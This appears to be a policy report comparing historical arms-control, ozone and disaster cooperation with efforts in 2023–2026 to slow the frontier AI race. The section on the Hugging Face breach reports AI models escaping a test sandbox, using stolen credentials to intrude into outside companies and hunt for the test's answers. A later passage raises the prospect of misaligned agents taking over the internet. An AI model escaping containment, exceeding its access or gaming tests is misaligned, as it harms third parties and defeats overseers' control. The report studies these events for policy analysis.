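The shared threat of terrorism did not produce lasting cooperation among the major powers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Russia helped American aircraft refuel and China shared intelligence. But the powers soon disagreed over the growing American presence in Central Asia, and later failed to agree on Syria even while the Islamic State was strong there. All of them opposed the terrorists, but they disagreed about which governments should benefit from the terrorists' defeat.

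Jones chose these cases by topic and recounted their history without scoring them on fixed criteria. The cases support his view that interests explain cooperation better than shared exposure to a threat does, but they can't show how often rivals cooperate, because he didn't try to count every danger that rivals faced together.

### What governments did after disasters

Hiroshima changed what governments would discuss, but it did not bring them to an agreement, although some people expect a disaster to succeed where warnings fail. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* excerpts a study of nuclear diplomacy from 1943 to 1951. The study found that radical plans for international control won wide support, even among sceptics, because people feared atomic war and had just lived through a catastrophic world war. It also found that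 this support could be "tenuous and fleeting".

Civil nuclear accidents allow a closer comparison. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, and no treaty followed. American power companies set up an institute to inspect each other's plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began offering safety reviews to countries that asked for them.

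In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish plant detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, governments had adopted two treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One requires a country to warn others of an accident that could affect them, and the other makes it easier to send help. The IAEA already had the experts and lawyers to draft the treaties, and the Soviet Union was already a member.

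The agency still existed in 2011, when the Fukushima accident in Japan received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments adopted only a voluntary action plan. Much of the fallout landed in the Pacific, and the treaties on warning and assistance were already in place. An institution may have been necessary for the quick response in 1986, but it was not sufficient.

Disease outbreaks have a similar record. The SARS outbreak of 2002–2003 led to stronger international reporting rules in 2005, even though China had resisted references to the outbreak's Chinese origins. The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 brought a large relief effort but no new treaty. COVID-19 was far worse than either and has so far produced an agreement that is not in force.

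The fastest agreements were the hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis and the two treaties that followed Chernobyl. They made it easier to communicate or send help, which requires little of a country in advance, and none of them limited missiles or reactors. A disaster can get governments to agree quickly on measures that most of them would have wanted anyway, but there is much less evidence that it gets them to accept burdensome limits.

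### Which weapons bans lasted

The same collection includes part of Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), which compares attempts to restrict weapons, including poison gas, submarines and blinding lasers. Scharre found that bans were easier when few countries had to take part, as in the Cold War. He also found that complete bans worked better than complicated rules about how to use a weapon, because each side could easily tell what was prohibited.

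Britain and Germany fought the Second World War without using poison gas on each other's troops or cities. They also tried at first to avoid bombing civilians. In August 1940 German aircraft hit central London, apparently by mistake, and Britain raided Berlin in reply. Soon both were bombing cities. "No gas" was a clear rule, but the limit on bombing civilians was harder to keep because bombers aiming at a factory could easily hit the houses beside it.

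Scharre argued that fear of retaliation restrains countries more than treaties do. Japan used chemical weapons against China, which had none, and Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers but did not gas armies that could retaliate in kind. This is strong evidence that horror at the weapon did not restrain them. Gas's limited usefulness may also explain the restraint, since it worked poorly against troops with masks and could slow an attacker's own advance.

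Scharre described the record on verification as mixed, because some successful bans had no inspections. The ban on biological weapons was among those Scharre considered more successful. Few countries have used such weapons in war, but the Soviet Union had a secret programme, so the ban looks successful only if it is judged by attacks rather than by weapons development.

Several causes may also produce the same result. Rosenthal and Stern's *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (2019) lists export controls, alliances, sanctions and inspections among the reasons so few countries have nuclear weapons. Only three of the nine nuclear-armed countries acquired their weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and four other countries gave up all of theirs. Rosenthal and Stern thought different measures might have mattered in different countries, so the number of nuclear-armed countries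 can't show how much the treaty achieved.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Recognition of the threat | Gain from acting alone | Key actors | Substitutes | Verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan, 1946** | High | None | Two powers | None | Inspectors in every country | No agreement |
| **Test ban, 1963** | High | Some, from less fallout | Three powers | Underground tests | From a distance | Members stopped testing in the air, but the arms race continued |
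| **Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968** | High | Varied by country | Two superpowers and perhaps 25 possible newcomers | Alliances | Inspections | Nine nuclear powers today |
| **SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972** | High | Little | Two powers | More warheads per missile | Satellites | Missile defences limited, but more warheads |
| **Biological weapons ban, 1972** | High | Large for the United States, little in Soviet eyes | Two main powers | Nuclear weapons | None | Massive Soviet cheating |
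| **Chernobyl treaties, 1986** | High | Some | Countries with reactors, and their neighbours | Not needed | Radiation monitors | Quick agreement on warning and help |
| **Ozone treaty, 1987** | Partial, then high from 1988 | Large for most industrial countries | A few chemical companies and their governments | Available soon afterwards | National reports and air samples | Nearly all the controlled chemicals phased out |
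| **INF Treaty, 1987** | High | Little | Two powers | Missiles at sea and on aircraft | Inspectors on site | Missiles destroyed, but the treaty ended in 2019 |
| **Climate treaties, 1992–2015** | High | Small, but growing as clean power gets cheaper | G20 countries, with 76% of emissions | Good for electricity, poor for some industries | National reports | Emissions more than 50% above 1990 |
| **Pandemic Agreement, 2025** | High | Large from hoarding vaccines, small from sharing | Vaccine producers and wherever an outbreak starts | None while doses are scarce | Weak | Not in force |

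Governments recognised a danger in every case in the table, so recognition can't explain why the outcomes differ. Recognition may still be necessary for cooperation, but the table has no cases without it to test this, because governments seldom negotiate about a danger that none of them has recognised.

Having few key actors wasn't enough to produce agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles in the 1987 INF Treaty, but they had failed to agree on anything in 1946. Verification fits the outcomes better than the number of actors does, since the biological weapons ban had no verification and suffered the worst cheating. But rivals choose how much verification to accept. Gorbachev welcomed inspectors when he was already less afraid of the United States, so easier relations may explain both the inspections and the treaty's success.

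### How far the comparison can go

With so few cases, some explanations will fit by luck. Suppose a researcher has eight cases and tests 20 conditions that have nothing to do with the outcome, each as random as a coin toss. Each condition has a 9 in 256 chance, or 3.5 per cent, of matching at least seven of the eight outcomes, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 51 per cent. Researchers also usually know how each case ended before they decide whether, for example, the politics were favourable, which makes a good fit even easier to find.

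Studying only successes can mislead in another way. Suppose governments negotiate over 40 dangers, 20 of which involve few producers. They succeed with five of those 20 and with one of the other 20. Someone who studies only the six successes will find few producers in five of them and may conclude that talks usually succeed when there are few producers, although 15 of those 20 failed. People discuss the ozone treaty so often because it worked. A fairer sample would include every shared danger that governments considered at the time, including those whose talks went nowhere and were forgotten. It would still leave out any race that ended in a catastrophe so large that nobody survived to study it.

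Writers now sometimes describe ozone loss as a threat to human survival, but few negotiators saw it that way when they agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The treaty is therefore poor evidence about what governments do when they believe everyone could die. The people who discussed the Baruch Plan did fear the destruction of civilisation, and they failed to agree.

The cases are also not independent. The United States and the Soviet Union appear repeatedly, and governments learn from earlier treaties. The climate negotiators of the 1990s followed the ozone model by agreeing on a general convention first and a protocol with binding cuts a few years later.

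That imitation makes ozone and climate more useful as a direct comparison than as two cases in a long list. Many of the same governments used much the same design for both problems within ten years, and scientists had warned them about both dangers. For most industrial countries, cutting CFCs was cheap and worth doing even if others didn't, while cutting fossil fuels was expensive and mostly benefited other countries. The comparison therefore supports the view that payoffs matter more than recognizing the threat. It can't show which difference in payoffs mattered most, because fossil fuels also had a far larger industry, far more producers and no ready replacement.

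## The AI race and attempts to slow it, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the ozone and missile talks, the race to build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) is still going on, so nobody can have chosen it as a case because it turned out well. It is also a closer test of the shared-threat hypothesis than the ozone treaty was, because the companies are racing, their heads have said publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe, and in 2026 several of them said they wanted to slow down.

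### Promises that depend on rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

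Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the company reasoned, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It now separates the steps it plans to take regardless of its rivals from more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. It also made three promises that depend on competitors:

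| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| **It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close** | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| **Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk** | Match or exceed their safety, and delay as needed to do so |
| **A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost** | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

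The second promise follows the sensible strategy in a trust game, which is to hold back if the others do. But Anthropic made no promise to delay when a competitor is close behind and careless, the situation in which Armstrong and colleagues found a strong temptation to cut corners. The second promise also requires evidence about every competitor. If there are four competitors, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of providing that evidence, all four will do so only 41 per cent of the time.

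OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had reserved a similar right in April 2025. In its revised Preparedness Framework, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change.

Anthropic named competition as a reason for its new policy. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But it is only an inference that competition made Anthropic's models less safe. The company wrote that it had not yet had to choose between pausing alone and keeping up with careless rivals, and nobody seems to have identified a model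 that the old policy would have stopped. A company may also prefer blaming its competitors to admitting that it no longer wants to keep a promise.

The change may have done more damage to trust in AI companies. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. In a trust game, such a loss of confidence can be enough to start a race. Anthropic had published three further revisions by the end of May.

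### The pause letter and the Hugging Face breach

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Prominent researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it. Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to support it, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. He founded a new AI company, xAI, that same year. None of the leading laboratories announced a pause.

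Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The statement did not ask them to stop anything, and their companies kept developing AI. The obvious explanation is that company leaders will endorse a warning more readily than a restriction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave another in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones.

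By June 2026 Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of pausing AI development. Pigman reported in *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* that the company thought a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but expected rivals to race ahead if only one company stopped. A pause would need several companies in several countries to stop together, under rules that let everyone check compliance. Anthropic warned that this would be harder than nuclear arms control, because AI training is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

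On 21 July OpenAI reported something close to a warning shot. During a cybersecurity test, its new GPT-5.6 Sol model and a stronger research model had broken out of a closed environment. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the models found an unknown flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials and other methods to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own models.

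Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* named a second victim, Modal Labs. It also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said this was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. OpenAI shut down the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access.

This was a real pause, but it is weak evidence for the shared-threat hypothesis. OpenAI's own models had attacked another company, so OpenAI faced embarrassment, possible legal trouble and a security problem that its rivals did not face. In Tan's model, a private loss like this one affects the decision to race, whereas a shared disaster cancels out.

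Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. That would fit a company in a hurry, but it is not enough to show that competition was the reason.

### Calls for a slower pace

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. By early August the statement had 1,324 signatories, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*.

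The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" that pacing would require, but did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted only the ability to pause later, not a pause now. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, called the letter the most important open letter in years and reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

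The statement is good evidence of shared concern, since staff at rival companies signed the same text and could see each other's names. It gave each company more reason to think that people inside the others would welcome a slowdown. But signatories could support it and still keep building new models.

Willison described another letter that summer, led by Microsoft and dated 24 July, that defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI signed it later, while Anthropic did not sign and published its own position. A company can consistently support both letters, but open-weight models make pacing harder because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

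Amodei's essay, published in September, went further than the staff statement. It followed an Anthropic researcher's resignation and public warning about AI. "We must slow the pace", Amodei wrote, arguing that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that progress had become much faster since about that summer. He also thought the Hugging Face incident could have been catastrophic if equally misaligned agents had been more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

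He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators:** each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Coordination among democracies:** companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
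3. **Global coordination:** democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and without conditions. That step makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not itself slow anyone down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is easier to sustain when companies cannot hide what they are building. The two steps that might slow development both depend on other people.

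Huamani and Chan reported that Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too. He also said his company did not need to wait for a new law or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. Musk responded favourably to Amodei's plan. Earlier in the year, Semafor reported that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had both suggested no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

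Both companies have since brought in evaluators. In October, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Each company can require some redactions.

Amodei cites this kind of imitation as the benefit of what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described asking new recruits who had turned down other companies to tell those companies which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Other companies almost always became more interested in those practices afterwards. He admitted that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier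 Essay*, replied that Anthropic is therefore drawing its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and the other towards superintelligence. He considers even the best of those practices badly inadequate.

The spread of embedded evaluators supports one of Amodei's claims, that a company can lead its rivals to copy a precaution by adopting it first. But a company sacrifices much less by embedding evaluators than by giving up its lead, so companies could copy each other's precautions for years and still race.

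### Who would gain from a slowdown

Some critics suspect that Anthropic wants to slow its competitors. Pigman reported that people in the industry and the White House had accused it of using safety to do this even before the September essay. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was proposing a slowdown while his company was winning. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had been boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but argued that AI companies should not be left to regulate themselves.

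If every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays in front, so an equal limit favors it over its rivals. China objects to a freeze on nuclear weapons for the same reason. The head of the leading company can sincerely fear the technology and still prefer a remedy that protects the company. Amodei promised in his September essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead. He also wants to keep American export controls, which restrict what China can buy.

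Other parts of his programme would bind Anthropic as much as anyone. In the second essay he asked for a federal law requiring risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. Mowshowitz quoted him opposing any weakening of companies' legal liability for harm, and arguing that states should be free in most areas to pass stricter laws. Barclay and Benard's experiment suggests that these proposals deserve more weight than general warnings, because they could harm the interests of the person making them. However, stricter laws can also favour large companies that can afford to comply.

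### Washington's response

President Donald Trump's government has worried about both the danger of AI and losing the race, sometimes in the same month. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that experts had missed for nearly two decades. Officials drafted an order giving the government 90 days to review the most powerful models before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the signing, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

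Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, with a voluntary 30-day review. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who attributed the delay to industry pushback, including from the investor David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Together with Trump's own explanation, this is unusually direct evidence that a government reduced a precaution because it feared losing a lead.

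Yet the government also restricted leading American companies. In June it applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. Nolan reported that the suspension lasted several weeks and that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These were the clearest cases in 2026 of anyone being forced to slow down. But the restrictions delayed the use of finished models, and a company can keep training its next model while the current one is off the market.

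On 29 September Trump gathered the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia at the White House to sign an Accord on Super Intelligence. Its one page of principles included internal controls, outside evaluators and oversight by the companies' boards. The accord was voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but Trump called it "morally binding". Basu summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

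Some members of Congress want binding rules. Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) cites the summer's hacking incidents as a reason for mandatory ones. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

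- **FRONTIER Act:** it would require evaluations but set no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act:** companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act:** the government could limit how fast capabilities grow and place its own evaluators inside companies. This is still a discussion draft, with one Republican supporter.

Only the SAFE AI Act would directly regulate the speed of development. Such a law would change the payoffs for every American company at once, so none would have to trust its domestic rivals. The Act would not bind Chinese companies, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If AI is now improving at twice its earlier rate, companies would make as much progress in those 18 months as they used to make in three years.

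### Talks between Washington and Beijing

After visiting Beijing in the spring, Trump said he had discussed working with China on AI safety. When Xi Jinping came to the United States in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel. But little more than a week later, on 2 October, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

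The leaders returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not explain what these would be, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The Chinese account was that AI should always remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) found no such commitment in the written statements released after the talks.

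The incident channel, like the hotline that followed the Cuban missile crisis, does not require either government to give up anything or slow down, so it provides little evidence that either would accept a limit that required sacrifice. The Shenzhen talks show that both leaders were willing to describe AI as a common problem, but the leaders had still not said what either country would do differently.

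### Whether development has slowed

METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They wanted to know how much faster the company's models were improving than between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

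| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| **METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks** | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| **Anthropic's index of benchmark scores** | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| **The same index, under other reasonable methods** | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| **Calculation including models from all developers** | 1.4 times |

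METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimates vary a lot, but all are above 1, so none suggests that Anthropic had slowed down.

Figures from other companies do not show a slowdown either. METR used data that OpenAI published in November to calculate, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that OpenAI's base models had been improving at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, but its internal measure of capabilities was still rising at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

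METR's study of Anthropic shows that the company most prominent in asking for a slowdown was speeding up when it asked. The study ended about six weeks after Amodei's September essay, and most of the progress it measured came earlier, so it cannot show that the calls for pacing failed.

The study is also an early test of embedded evaluators. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reported that Anthropic made this claim less confidently in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed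 Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public would probably not have learned this without an evaluator inside the company.

But the public did not see most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the material that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Coe and Vaynman described the same problem in arms control, where information that would reassure a rival may also help it compete. METR could still publish its conclusions, but with so little of the evidence public, they would have been useful mainly to competitors that trusted METR.

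On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The policy's February wording calls for ambitious security research, close monitoring of AI development and outside review once the threshold is met. It requires a delay only if the company is clearly ahead, or if all its competitors are demonstrably safer.

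### What restraint has cost

Anthropic announced two more measures on 30 November. It had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it to help develop more capable ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that Amodei himself recommends waiting 60 to 90 days.

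The length of the wait before researchers can use a new model makes a large difference. In an invented example, the new model doubles the speed of research, and its successor would then take 90 days to develop. During a wait, researchers keep working with the old model at half the speed. A 14-day wait would extend the 90 days to 97, or by 8 per cent. A 60-day wait would extend them to 120, or by 33 per cent, and a 90-day wait to 135, or by 50 per cent.

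Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the offer hopelessly inadequate. He imagined six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off, and the 14-day waits would then add at most 84 days in total. The proportional effect would be larger if development became so fast that AI could produce a successor in a week, since a 14-day wait could stretch each generation to three weeks. That scenario is closer to the sudden runaway progress Amodei says the measure is meant to prevent, but 14 days leaves people very little time to study each new model.

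These measures and the earlier ones differ in what they cost and in how far they depend on others:

| Step | Cost to those who took it | Depends on others? |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI pauses training and shelves a model** | Lost research time and the use of a model | No |
| **OpenAI postpones its share sale** | Delayed access to public investors | No |
| **Anthropic admits embedded evaluators** | Unwelcome findings and some loss of secrecy | No |
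| **OpenAI admits embedded evaluators** | Some loss of secrecy | Not formally, but it followed Anthropic |
| **Anthropic postpones pretraining** | At least six weeks | No |
| **Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait** | Up to two weeks for each frontier model | No, but it calls the wait an experiment |
| **"Pacing the Frontier"** | Little | Yes, it asks governments to act |
| **White House accord** | Little so far | Voluntary for each company |
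| **Limits on speed across the industry** | Nothing yet | Yes, on rivals and governments |
| **US-China "joint guardrails"** | Nothing yet | Yes, on both governments |

Postponing its share sale cost OpenAI less than it might have. Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu noted that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in the meantime.

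In February, Anthropic argued that it could not promise to restrain itself while rivals carried on, but nine months later it delayed pretraining by at least six weeks without waiting for them. The delay is evidence against the claim that competition makes any unilateral restraint impossible. It is only weak evidence against the claim that competition limits how much restraint a company will accept, since a leading company may be able to spare six weeks but not a year.

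The company also benefited from the delay. It moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, which it might have wanted to do even without competitors. Its shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors did not obviously object, though share prices move for many reasons. Amodei has said that Anthropic will delay pretraining further if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by January, a condition that the company set and will judge itself.

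## Proposed AI agreements compared with the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol began with limits on eight chemicals. People who want a comparable agreement on AI have not settled what it should limit. Their proposals range from keeping humans in charge of certain weapons to banning superintelligence everywhere, and one would rely on threats instead of a treaty.

| Proposal | What it would require | Of whom | How others would check | What a violator would face |
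|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban on narrow uses** | Human involvement in military decisions | Governments | Not yet explained | Not yet explained |
| **Testing before release** | Safety tests for each powerful model | AI companies | Outside evaluators or national AI institutes | A blocked release |
| **Speed limit** | Less research that makes AI more capable | Leading companies, then countries | Audits of computing use, or measures of capability | Rivals speeding up again |
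| **Prohibition** | No large training runs and no research towards superintelligence | Every country | Chip tracking, inspectors and interviews | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| **Warning signs with brakes** | Slowing specified work when agreed signs appear | The United States and China | Imperfect checks that catch enough cheating | Penalties that outweigh the gain |
| **Threatened sabotage** | No formal promise | Any state nearing superintelligence | Espionage | Cyberattacks, or strikes on data centres |

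### Uses and releases

A ban on narrow uses of AI is the easiest agreement for rivals to accept because they can keep competing to develop the technology. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, according to the American government, the two leaders agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but that neither side has explained how this would work. Inspectors would find it much harder to confirm that a person will approve each launch than to count missiles, because a software update could remove the approval step. A rule requiring human approval for nuclear launches might survive without inspections, since no government wants its own missiles to fire by mistake.

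Testing before release would affect companies more. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI* (Leath, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei proposed letting the government block unsafe systems "in a narrow way". The American think tank IFP recommends that Washington and Beijing write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. Each country could run the same tests on its own models and share only the results. But a test before release comes too late if a model causes harm while it is still inside the company. One of the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had not yet been released.

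Some supporters of talks don't want them to go much further. A former official suggested that the talks should seek modest limits on both countries, but Brookings, an American research institute, objected that this would treat the talks as arms control. Greminger supports a "light" global compact with shared definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and a collective response. Both approaches are easier to negotiate than a limit on development, but neither would do much to slow a race.

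### Limits on speed

An agreement to limit the speed of AI development needs a way to measure progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to train a model whose loss falls below a common limit until the company had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. This resembles pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms wait for safety research to catch up.

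Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing his own company's figures, but he cautioned that loss doesn't cover the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose limiting the share of its computing power that a company uses to make AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers. Companies would log every task their chips perform, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen concede that a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6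 per cent of the company's total computing power, a company reporting 20 per cent might be using 26, which is still far below 66.

Such a cut would slow progress less than its size suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research. On that assumption, going from 66 to 20 per cent would reduce research compute by 70 per cent but research speed by only about 45 per cent.

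The most detailed plan for a slowdown between countries is Plan A, by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips, and all training takes place in audited data centres. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

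A cruder limit would be easier to check. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes capping the electrical capacity of new data centres. Large building sites are visible to satellites, so neither country would have to reveal what its computers were doing. But companies could still build more capable AI in their existing data centres by improving their algorithms.

### A prohibition on superintelligence

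In an October 2025 statement, researchers and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supported building it. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, which did not explain how a ban would work.

The following month, a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft treaty (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). It measures training by the number of arithmetic operations involved:

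- **Above 10²⁴ operations:** training is illegal.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴:** training needs approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- **Below 10²²:** training needs no approval.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

The treaty would also ban keeping more than 16 H100s, or chips with equivalent power, together outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the usual unit for AI computing, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small group could not break the main limit quickly.

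The United States and China would run the agreement together, and each would have a veto. Scher and colleagues expect the two to persuade or pressure nearly every other country to join. Members would start with sanctions and export controls against a violator, and could disrupt its project if those failed. The ban might last for decades. The draft also restricts research, and inspectors would check compliance by interviewing scientists and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. They acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful technology and America's lead, and that governments could abuse its surveillance powers.

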